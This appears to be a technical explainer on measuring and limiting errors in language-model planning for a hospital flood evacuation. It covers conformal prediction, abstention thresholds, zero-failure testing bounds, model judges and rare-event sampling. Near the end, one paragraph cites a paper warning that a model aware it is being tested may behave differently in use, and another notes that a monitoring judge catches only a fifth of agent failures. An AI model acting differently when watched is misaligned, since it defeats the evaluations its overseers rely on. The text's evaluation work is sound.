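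Voting only at the end of a plan is too late to correct many early mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting over complete agent runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 17 points for questions answered in a single turn. It attributes the smaller gain to early wrong actions, which often determined how the rest of the run went.

Splitting a task into parts does not always help. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), an agent completed 70% of short phone tasks when it split them and 78% when it did not. The difference may be due to chance, but splitting raised the cost per task from 38 to 63 cents.

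None of these experiments tried step voting on a plan with many valid solutions. For the evacuation, step voting is probably most useful for preparing the facts. A model can answer separately for each of the 40 patients whether they need a ventilator, oxygen or a stretcher. Each question has one right answer, and a mistake about one patient does not change the prompt for the next. A solver can then assign the beds, nurses and vehicles together.

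## Deciding when to withhold a plan

If 14 of 20 sampled answers indicate that patient 9 can travel sitting up, the hospital can use that answer or ask a nurse. Asking the nurse is an example of *abstention*, which means withholding an answer or a plan and passing the case to a person or a fallback procedure. Samples often repeat the same mistake, so agreement among them is a weak guide to when to abstain. The hospital should set the cutoff for abstaining using a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known correct answers.

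### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* uses a calibration set to turn almost any score into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the hospital knows how each of nine past patients had to travel: seated, on a stretcher, with oxygen or on a ventilator. It wants the candidate set to contain the right answer for at least 80% of new patients.

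1. Software asks the model ten times how each of the nine patients should travel.
2. Each patient's score is the share of samples that did not give the right answer. In order, the nine scores are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.
3. The software takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the permitted error rate. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.6.
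4. For a new patient, the software returns every answer that would score 0.6 or less, which means every answer with at least four of the ten votes.

| New patient | Votes | Candidate set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Stretcher 9, seated 1 | Stretcher | The software releases the answer |
| 22 | Stretcher 5, seated 4, oxygen 1 | Stretcher, seated | A nurse chooses |
| 23 | Stretcher 3, seated 3, oxygen 2, ventilator 2 | Empty | A nurse decides |

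The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new patient along with the other nine. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the others, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The chance that it is among the lowest eight is therefore 80%, or more if there are ties.

With a 95% target, the formula gives a rank of ten, but there are only nine scores, so the software would have to return all four answers every time. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% target requires at least 99.

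### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the candidate set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are all random draws from the same population. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but a poor model produces larger or less useful sets.

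The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital's threshold can cover fewer cases than the target. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is about an 11% chance that the threshold will cover fewer than 85% of future cases.

The guarantee also does not give the probability that the answer for patient 21 is right, or ensure that the sets meet their target within a rare group. If 5% of patients are children, the sets could miss the right answer for every child and still meet a 90% target overall by including it for 95% of adults.

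The coverage guarantee can fail when the model's settings change, even if the patients stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions with a 90% target, the candidate sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. With thresholds calibrated under other settings, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case, though some mismatches did little harm.

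For example, the customer-service agent described earlier escalated the case with probability 0.202 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same scores give 0.087. A cutoff of 0.15 would keep escalation as a candidate at the first temperature and drop it at the second, even when escalation is right. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each setting in use and applying the most permissive threshold. This preserves the guarantee for all of those settings but makes the candidate sets larger.

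### Errors among released answers

The error rate over all cases can be far lower than the residual error rate, as it was in An and colleagues' test. Suppose the hospital now has 500 past patients with known answers, and releases the most frequent answer only if that answer gets enough of the ten votes.

| Votes required | Answers released | Wrong answers released | As a share of all 500 cases | As a share of released answers |
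|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4 | 0.8% | 2% |
| 8 | 320 | 16 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 6 | 420 | 42 | 8.4% | 10% |
| No minimum | 500 | 75 | 15% | 15% |

Conformal prediction limits how often the candidate set misses the right answer across all cases. It sets no separate limit for cases where the set has only one answer, which are the ones the hospital releases.

To limit errors among released answers, the hospital can test the release rule. Suppose it will accept an error rate of at most 5%. If the true rate for unanimous answers were 5%, a sample of 200 would contain four or fewer wrong answers only 2.6% of the time. The sample had four, which is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. Exactly 5% of the sampled answers that met the eight-vote rule were wrong, so that rule fails the test.

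Testing several thresholds raises the probability of approving a bad one by chance. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, face the same problem when deciding how early a model may stop reasoning. They test thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails. If the hospital does this and accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold, it can approve the unanimous rule, but the next threshold fails and testing stops there.

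### Mouzouni's reliability level

Mouzouni applies conformal prediction to ranked answers. The software asks a language model each question ten times, groups answers with the same meaning, and ranks the groups by votes. A calibration case's score is the position of its first acceptable answer. If the threshold computed from these scores is 2, the software returns the top two answers for every new question.

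Because none of the samples may be acceptable, the method ends each ranking with a flag meaning "none of the sampled answers". If seven samples are B and three are C, the ranking is B, C, flag. A threshold of 2 returns B and C, and a threshold of 3 also returns the flag. With probability at least 1 − α, the returned set contains an acceptable answer or, if no sample was acceptable, the flag.

This guarantee can be weak for individual cases. If all ten samples are B, then B ranks first and the flag second, so a threshold of 2 returns both. Every unanimous answer is then flagged, whether it is right or wrong. GPT-4.1 had a threshold of 2 on three of the five benchmarks, and the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of the questions in those benchmarks.

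The two error rates also differed widely on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Of 500 candidate sets, ten (2%) had neither an acceptable answer nor a flag, well within the permitted 10%. But only 57 sets had no flag, so the error rate among those was 17.5% (10 of 57), even though each offered two answers.

Mouzouni's simpler *reliability level* estimates how often the vote is right. It is the number of calibration cases in which the most frequent answer was acceptable, divided by n + 1. Across 15 combinations of five models and five benchmarks, it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions. The TruthfulQA figure is doubtful because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without an answer key. The best result on a benchmark with an answer key was 96.0%, for GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics.

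All these tests used old models and single questions rather than plans. A hospital could still use a reliability level to decide whether a model is good enough for a type of question, but not to choose which patients a nurse should check, since the level is the same for all of them.

The labels in the calibration set must also be correct. When GPT-4.1 judged answers without an answer key, it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote the answers, so clinicians should label the hospital's cases.

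### Robots that ask for help

Researchers first applied conformal prediction to language model plans in robotics. In 2023, Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced a system called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model proposes four next actions, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those above a threshold. The robot carries out the option if only one remains and asks a person to choose if several do. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which bowl to use if there is a metal one and a plastic one on the counter.

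Because small error rates per step add up over a long plan, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so a three-step task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 scores 0.3. With a threshold set from these scores, the candidate sets contain the right action at every step in the chosen share of tasks.

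In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. A weaker model could also meet a target by asking more often. On kitchen tasks with an 85% target, plans were right 87% of the time with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but PaLM-2L needed help in 67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86%.

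The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. With PaLM-2L, the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it failed to execute some correct choices. A single remaining option can also be wrong. In *DROM*, a 2026 framework for robot arms, a fifth of the requests that needed several skills produced a set of only one skill, and the system wrongly treated them as clear.

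Several successors try to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) takes the threshold into account when training the planning model, penalizing it when the candidate set contains both the right action and a rival. The paper reports fewer requests for help than with ordinary training. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) instead has the model infer what the user wants before it scores the options, which also made the sets smaller.

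*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studied robots that follow written directions through buildings. Calibrating on individual steps fell short of the target. With one model and a 90% target, the sets of possible moves included the right one at 85.4% of steps. Calibrating on the worst step of each route raised this to 96.5%, but the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

When new routes resembled the calibration routes, the share of routes for which the set contained the right move at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In buildings the robots had not seen, that share fell below the target in five of six comparisons. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes a remedy for vehicle-like motion planning. The system observes a condition such as traffic density, generates artificial data for that condition and recalibrates on those data, with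 a margin for differences between artificial and real data. A hospital could recalibrate on simulated floods in the same way, but it would need evidence that the margin covered the difference between simulated and real floods.

Feliren and colleagues also measured the effect of giving the robot help. The robot asked for help whenever the set exceeded a certain size, and a simulator that knew the route supplied the right move.

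| Robot asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

Each extra question helped less than the earlier ones. Going from the third row to the fourth more than doubled the ask rate and added 7.7 percentage points of success. These figures are optimistic because they assume the human helper is always right.

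In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use robot controllers that estimate how far each proposed movement is from what an expert would do, and query an expert program if the estimate exceeds a threshold. One query changes everything the robot observes afterwards, so the researchers run the calibration tasks from start to finish with each candidate threshold and count the failures. Among the thresholds that pass a statistical test, they choose the one with the fewest queries.

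The test divides the permitted risk of approving a bad threshold equally among the candidates, which is stricter than testing them in a fixed order. With three candidates and a total risk of 5%, each is allowed 1.7%, so the hospital's unanimous rule, at 2.6%, would fail.

The controllers reached their target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed it by 1.1 percentage points in the other, but the targets were low, at 35% to 80%. One controller completed 72.0% of tasks on average when it chose when to ask for help, but only 65.5% when it asked equally often at random. On long tasks, that controller asked for help at 66.3% of decisions and completed 42.7% of tasks. Adding the expert's corrections to the robot's memory changed its behavior, so the researchers had to recalibrate with fresh cases.

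### Choosing the threshold from costs

A target such as 90% or 95% is often just a convention. The hospital can instead compare the cost of releasing an answer with the cost of withholding it. If a wrong answer costs W, a review costs R and the delay costs D, releasing an answer with error probability e costs e × W on average. Withholding it costs R + D, assuming that the nurse finds the right answer. Release is cheaper when

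`e < (R + D) / W`

Suppose the hospital assigns a penalty of 400 points to a wrong answer, 10 to a review and 10 to the delay it causes. It should then release answers without review only if their error rate is below 20/400, or 5%. In the table of 500 past patients, 12 of the 120 answers with eight or nine votes were wrong, or 10%, so a nurse should check such answers. The rule that requires eight votes releases them. Its overall error rate is exactly 5% only because the average includes the more accurate unanimous answers. Over all 500 patients, the total penalty is 7,600 points when the rule requires ten votes and 10,000 when it requires eight.

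If rising water raises the penalty for delay to 50 points, the break-even error rate becomes 60/400, or 15%. The hospital should then also release the answers with eight or nine votes, but still withhold those with six or seven, of which 26% are wrong.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Assigning a stretcher to a patient who could sit up wastes space, while missing a patient's need for a ventilator can kill them. If the second mistake loses 40,000 points and a review loses 20, the review is worthwhile unless the error probability is below 0.05%. Every row in the table is well above that threshold. The hospital could therefore release a "stretcher" answer after a fairly strong vote but have a nurse check every answer that rules out a ventilator.

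### When reviewers are overloaded

Requiring a unanimous vote withholds 60% of answers, or those for 24 of the 40 inpatients. One nurse spending ten minutes on each would need four hours to review them. If the ambulances must leave sooner, the hospital can add nurses, shorten the reviews or release more answers without review.

Suppose a careful nurse misses 5% of the wrong answers and a hurried one misses 30%, and neither changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the error rates in the table hold, the options for one nurse are:

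| Votes required | Time per review | Total time | Expected wrong answers among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.0 |
| 8 | 10 minutes | 2.4 hours | 1.5 |

With 2.4 hours available, the hospital does better to release more answers and review the rest carefully. Withholding more answers and reviewing them quickly would be better if the hurried nurse missed fewer than about 21% of the wrong ones. The hospital should therefore measure how much accuracy its reviewers lose under time pressure.

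Overload also makes delays more harmful, because each new case waits behind the others. If nine cases arrive each hour and the nurse can review six, 12 will be waiting after four hours, and the next to arrive will wait two hours. Reviewing cases in order of possible harm would put a patient who may need a ventilator ahead of one who may be able to sit up. Patients still waiting at the deadline need a cautious default, such as a stretcher and a trained nurse, but the hospital may not have enough of either.

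The coordinator should have any looser threshold ready before the flood. The tests that Liu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use cover all the approved thresholds at once, so an operator can prepare a normal rule and a busy-night rule and switch between them. In the example, only the unanimous rule met the 5% limit, so someone with authority should decide in advance whether to accept the higher error rate that comes with requiring eight votes. The tests also assume that busy-night cases are like those in the calibration set, but a flood may bring harder cases as well as more of them.

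## Measuring the errors that remain

A release threshold limits the errors on one kind of question, such as how a patient should travel. The hospital also needs the residual error rate of the complete system, including its drafts, checks, votes and referrals. It can estimate that rate only from whole plans whose true quality is known.

### Setting up the test

Testers first have to decide what counts as one trial. The hospital should count whole plans, because the error rate per decision does not determine how many plans contain an error. A mission is a larger unit than a plan because it includes carrying the plan out. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) counts requests, and defines reliability as the probability that the system plans and executes a response before the request's deadline. By that definition, a faultless evacuation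 plan is a failure if it arrives after the floodwater does. The paper also notes that planning software can fail even after programmers have removed every bug.

The testers should grade errors by severity, using criteria they wrote before seeing any results. A misspelt crew name and a ventilated patient without a nurse are both errors, but the coordinator learns very little from a single rate that combines them. Each grade needs its own rate and upper limit.

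The test cases must resemble those the system will meet, including nights with a closed bridge and nights when no valid plan exists. Choosing cases for convenience limits what the results can show. For example, He and colleagues tested Soteria on 43 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks, all from three areas involving files, documents and command lines, so the results describe those areas rather than Toolathlon as a whole.

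Testers have to freeze the whole system before the test starts. According to Li and Long, this covers the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of votes, the verifier, the code that reads the answers, and the rules for stopping early and breaking ties. The hospital would also freeze the model version, the formal rules and the release thresholds. If testers correct a rule after seeing a failure, they need to test the corrected system on new cases.

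Labels must come from a source other than the checks under test. If the program that releases plans also labels them, it will find no errors in what it released. A second program may not catch errors in specifications it shares with the first. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a test of how messages affect the safety of agents, used a separate program to recheck its scoring and found no mismatch in 1,200 reference cases. But both programs followed the same written specifications, and the paper acknowledges that their agreement does not show that the specifications say what was intended. At the hospital, clinicians should label plans from the patients' notes without seeing the system's verdicts.

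It also helps to specify the correct result before the system runs, because some failures produce no error message. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this for 640 edits to program files. When a file had shifted by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted it 99.1% of the time without an error message. An evaluation based only on error messages would have counted those edits as successes.

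Labels contain errors too. In *AlphaEval* (2026), two experts and a model judge marked 1,000 grading points, and agreement between pairs, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.69 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. If clinicians mislabel 1% of plans, the hospital can't measure an error rate of 0.1% unless several people check each apparent failure and a sample of the apparent successes.

The result should give both the error rate among released plans and the share of plans released. A 1% error rate means something different when the system releases 300 of 1,000 plans than when it releases 900. The number released also determines how much evidence the test provides. If none of the 300 released plans is wrong, the evidence comes from 300 trials, not 1,000.

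### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails each of n independent trials with probability p. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

`(1 - p)^n = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. For example, in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation procedure wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which gives an exact limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% from 3/n.

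| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 207 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 28,080 | about 1 in 9,400 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The second row gives the number of tasks on which Soteria broke none of its formal rules, and the fourth gives the number of episodes in which VerAct violated no constraint. Both limits cover only the violations that the testers' rules could detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, saying that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before believing there was none.

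The limit is much weaker for subsets of a test. Soteria's 207 tasks included 50 airline tasks, and finding no violations in those 50 alone is consistent with a violation rate of up to 5.8%. If only 30 of the hospital's 300 test plans involve children, the limit for children is close to 10%.

Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

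### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the cases that arise in use, and repeated runs of the same task violate that assumption. Four models ran Soteria's 207 tasks, for a total of 828 clean runs, but those runs cover only the types of request found in the 207 tasks.

The same problem could greatly weaken the VerAct figure. Nguyen reports 28,080 episodes with four models, or 7,020 per model if evenly divided. The abstract does not give the number of distinct tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that each model ran 351 tasks 20 times. If every task either always fails or never does, the extra 19 runs add no information, and the upper limit for new tasks is 3/351, or about 1 in 117.

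Most systems fall between the extremes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures where with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. For estimating an average, m runs on each task make the total number of runs worth roughly

`runs / (1 + (m - 1) × intraclass correlation)`

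independent trials. With 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 7,020 runs would be worth about 670.

When a test records some failures, testers can estimate the margin of error by resampling the results. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, draws tasks at random with replacement and then draws runs within each chosen task, which keeps runs of the same task together. This method doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample will also have none.

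Repeated runs also show what kind of errors a system makes. Two planners could each succeed in 90% of runs but fail in different ways. The first always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task. Over five runs per task, the first would get all five right on 90% of tasks and the second on 59%. Voting would help only the second planner, because the first fails on the same tasks every time.

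Repeated runs also matter when comparing set-ups, because the worse one may score higher in a single run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a standard formula to calculate how many runs a dependable comparison needs. If half the variation in single-run scores reflects real differences between set-ups, averaging four runs of each raises that share to 80%. If the share starts at only a fifth, reaching 80% takes 16 runs of each. The variation between runs also depends on the type of work. In *AlphaEval*, three runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on finance tasks and 4.7 on procurement tasks.

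### Rates too low to test

Thirty thousand trials may be practical, but the aircraft industry's requirements would take far more testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies side by side cuts the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

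They then considered two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs one by one, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

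The other is N-version programming, here with three versions. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two actually fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate about 300-fold. Experiments can show that versions fail together more often than independence predicts, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't show that versions are independent enough for such low rates.

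They allow one exception, for systems that get few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. A planner nearly qualifies. If one evacuation plan takes five minutes to draft and check, 30,000 simulated cases take 2,500 hours of computing, or about a day on 100 machines. But testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli observed often takes longer than producing it. If clinicians spent 30 minutes on each plan, they would need 15,000 hours, more than eight years of one person's work. The test would also require 30,000 realistic flood scenarios.

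*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) updates this argument by proving that when the true rate of harm is below a certain level, which depends on the largest feasible test, a test that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety. For example, a system that fails once in a million trials has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Passing therefore barely separates the two, although the second fails ten times as often. The paper recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and require other kinds of evidence. It also warns that a model that infers it is being tested may behave differently than it does in use, and that combining several tests does not overcome this.

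Proof is the main alternative to trials, because it covers inputs that nobody tried. If engineers have proved that the evacuation checker rejects every plan with 11 patients for ten beds, the hospital needs no trials to estimate how often a correctly running checker lets such a plan through. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. That favours proving properties of a small, separate checker over trying to prove anything about the language model itself.

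The proof does not cover errors such as a missing rule, an expired certificate in the roster, or a bed that was taken an hour ago. Many of these are common enough to test for. If one roster in 200 contains an expired certificate, a test of 600 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one. Proof and testing therefore suit different parts of the problem, and the overall claim can be no stronger than what the tests support about whatever has been neither proved nor tested. Butler and Finelli applied their argument to proof too, writing that at very low failure rates, engineers cannot show by experiment that formal verification works better than running several versions. The choice has to rest on extrapolation or some other kind of reasoning.

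### Choosing the best of several set-ups

Engineers usually test several combinations of prompt, temperature and number of votes and keep the one that scores best, so the winning score is partly luck. Suppose 25 set-ups all have a true error rate of 5% and each answers 100 questions. Each set-up has a 3.7% chance of making at most one error. If the results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the 25 will make at most one error, and the engineers may then report an error rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 5%.

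Li and Long measured the effect on real outputs. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer school mathematics problems under 25 set-ups. In each of 3,000 draws, they took 150 problems at random, picked the set-up with the fewest errors on them, calculated a standard 95% upper limit (the Wilson bound) for its error rate, and compared the limit with its error rate on the remaining problems. The limit should have been too low in about 5% of the draws, but it was too low in 22.5%. In four such experiments, the average for set-ups fixed in advance was between 4.2% and 6.8%. When the choice was among only four or five set-ups, the limit was too low in just over 8% of draws.

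The simplest remedy is to choose a set-up on one set of cases and measure its error rate on another. This requires more labelled cases, and the second set can be used only once, because an engineer who picks a different set-up after seeing the second result is now using that set to choose as well.

Li and Long's correction lets an engineer choose a recipe and measure its error rate on the same cases. Before seeing any data, the engineer gives each recipe a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The correction in effect divides the 5% risk of a wrong limit among the recipes by weight, so a recipe with a small weight needs stronger evidence. With 25 equal weights, each recipe gets 0.2%. For a test with no errors, the limit then rises from 3/n to 6.2/n, so choosing among 25 recipes takes about twice as many cases to reach the same limit. The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm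 of the number of recipes, so the increase stays moderate even for hundreds of them.

Giving favoured recipes more weight helps keep their limits from rising as more recipes are added. In one experiment, a family of default recipes received half the total weight. The limit for the best default recipe stayed at 19.9% while the total number of recipes grew from 337 to 2,787. With equal weights, the limit for the same recipe rose from 20.3% to 21.2%.

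The full method is a *PAC-Bayes certificate*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It holds at every sample size at once, so the engineer can watch the results arrive and stop at any time. It also covers systems that choose a recipe at random for each question. In the main test, the engineer used 659 labelled problems to choose among one, three, five and nine votes. Five votes did best, with an error rate of 3.9% on both those problems and the held-out half, and the certificate guaranteed a rate of at most 10.9%. Across 12,000 random splits in four experiments, its bound was never too low.

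A limit nearly three times the actual rate is safe but loose, and most of the looseness does not come from the correction for choosing among set-ups. A simpler method, which splits the 5% equally among the four set-ups and still allows stopping at any time, gave a limit of 6.7% on the same data. The hospital should use this method for a short list of fixed set-ups. The PAC-Bayes formula still needs many more cases when the error rate is small. With four set-ups to choose from, getting a limit within twice the true rate takes 571 cases if the true rate is 10%, 4,076 if it is 2%, and 8,917 if it is 1%.

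### When a model does the grading

Labelling is slow, so many testers ask a language model to grade the results. This is risky. The GPT-4.1 judge in Mouzouni's tests approved 38% to 94% of wrong answers, though the 94% is imprecise because it comes from only 32 wrong answers. When the judge graded GPT-4.1's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, it approved 86% of the about 106 wrong ones. It approved 96.2% of all the answers there, when only 78.8% were right. On a film recommendation benchmark, asking the judge up to 20 times and taking the majority changed its approval rate by less than one percentage point. It approved 73.6% of answers on that benchmark and 75.2% were right, but only 60% of its individual verdicts were correct. The two rates were close because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections happened to nearly cancel out.

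If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 92% of the hospital's plans. On plans with known labels, it passes 97% of good ones and 50% of bad ones. If a share g of plans is good, the judge should pass 0.97g + 0.50(1 − g). Setting this equal to 0.92 and solving for g gives

`(0.92 - 0.50) / (0.97 - 0.50) = 0.89`

so about 89% of the plans are good and 11% are bad, not 8%. This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to model judges and adds a margin of error.

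Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied when the correction fails. Much depends on the denominator, the gap between the two pass rates, here 0.47. An error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 1/0.47, or 2.1, points in the result. As the gap narrows, the result becomes very sensitive to the judge's assumed error rate:

| Bad plans the judge passes | Corrected share of good plans |
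|---|---|
| 30% | 93% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 85% | 58% |

The hospital may not know which row applies. If its labelled set has 20 bad plans and the judge passes ten, the judge's true pass rate for bad plans could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%, and the corrected share of good plans anything from 93% down to 79%. Testers can add bad plans by planting faults in good ones, but planted faults may be easier for a judge to spot than natural ones. If the judge passes bad plans as often as good ones, the formula's denominator is zero and it gives no answer.

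Even a decent judge cannot measure rare errors. With the rates above, the pass rate would be 97% if every plan were good and 96.5% if 1% were bad. On 1,000 plans, chance alone moves the pass rate by about one point either way, which is too much to distinguish the two cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a judge catches one failure in five and flags none of 1,000 plans, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5%, compared with 0.3% for a judge that catches every failure. If nobody has measured how many failures the judge catches, the absence of flags sets no upper limit.

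The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on the plans under test and on the labelled ones. Fiedler found that this assumption failed when Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. The gap between the pass rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Using one set of judge error rates for both models can make the worse model look better, and in the case study such a comparison gave the wrong ranking with high confidence. The hospital should therefore measure the judge's error rates again whenever it changes the planner.

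Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ was steadier. People label a random sample of the system's own plans, and the judge grades both that sample and the rest. Suppose people find 88% of the sample good, while the judge passes 91% of the sample and 92% of the rest. The judge's pass rate is one point higher on the rest, so PPI++ adds part of that point to the 88%. The less closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels, the smaller that part is. If the judge is useless, the estimate uses the human labels alone, so a bad judge wastes effort but does little harm to the estimate.

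The correction works well in easier conditions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it called 87.1% of the similar pairs similar and 3.2% of the others, a gap of 0.84. The researchers resampled whole papers and the judge's error rates together, so the margins of error reflected uncertainty in both, but they still had to assume that the error rates stayed constant across 65,704 pairs.

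### Searching for rare failures

If a planner omits a ventilator nurse once in 100,000 drafts, a sample of 10,000 drafts will probably not contain the error. *Importance sampling* takes drafts from a model altered to make the error more often, then corrects the count for the alteration. Suppose the altered model omits the nurse once in 100 drafts, so each omission is 1,000 times as likely. In 10,000 drafts it makes the error about 100 times. Each omission counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the total is about 0.1 failures in 10,000 drafts, which matches the original planner's rate of one in 100,000.

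The method goes wrong if the altered model misses some ways of failing. It may often omit the nurse but hardly ever assign one nurse to two ambulances, even though the original model makes both mistakes. The estimate will then usually be too low, but it will jump when the second mistake does turn up, because that mistake has a large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Searching for inputs that trigger a failure has a similar weakness. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no such input for the rarest failures, and the method then gives an estimate of zero, which an auditor should read as a failed search.

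Another approach breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose one draft in 100 runs short of nurses, one in 100 of those assigns a nurse twice, and one in 100 of those does so for a ventilated patient. The combined probability is one in a million, but each stage takes only a few hundred or a few thousand drafts to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes software that samples from the unaltered model and regularly shifts computation to half-finished outputs that seem to be heading for a failure. If it continues one such output four times, each continuation gets a quarter of the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The software picks the outputs by reading the model's internal activity, so it needs access that many commercial providers do not give.

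These methods can estimate failure probabilities too low for plain sampling to measure, but only for failures defined well enough for a program to recognize. They usually estimate the risk for given prompts, so calculating a failure rate for real floods also requires knowing how often each kind of flood occurs.

### Monitoring after release

The measured rate applies to the frozen system and the test cases, and both will change. The hospital should have clinicians check a random sample of released plans, whatever the automatic checks decided. Reviewing only the plans a judge flags would leave out the errors the judge misses. Clinicians should also check a smaller sample of withheld plans to see whether the system has begun to reject good ones.

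Evacuations are too rare for this, but the hospital could use the same system for routine transfers. If clinicians check ten released plans a week and find no errors, it takes 30 weeks to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 1%. The same checks can detect a sudden deterioration sooner. If the error rate jumps to 5%, clinicians have an 87% chance of finding at least one bad plan within four weeks. Routine transfers do not show how the system performs in a flood, so exercises remain necessary.

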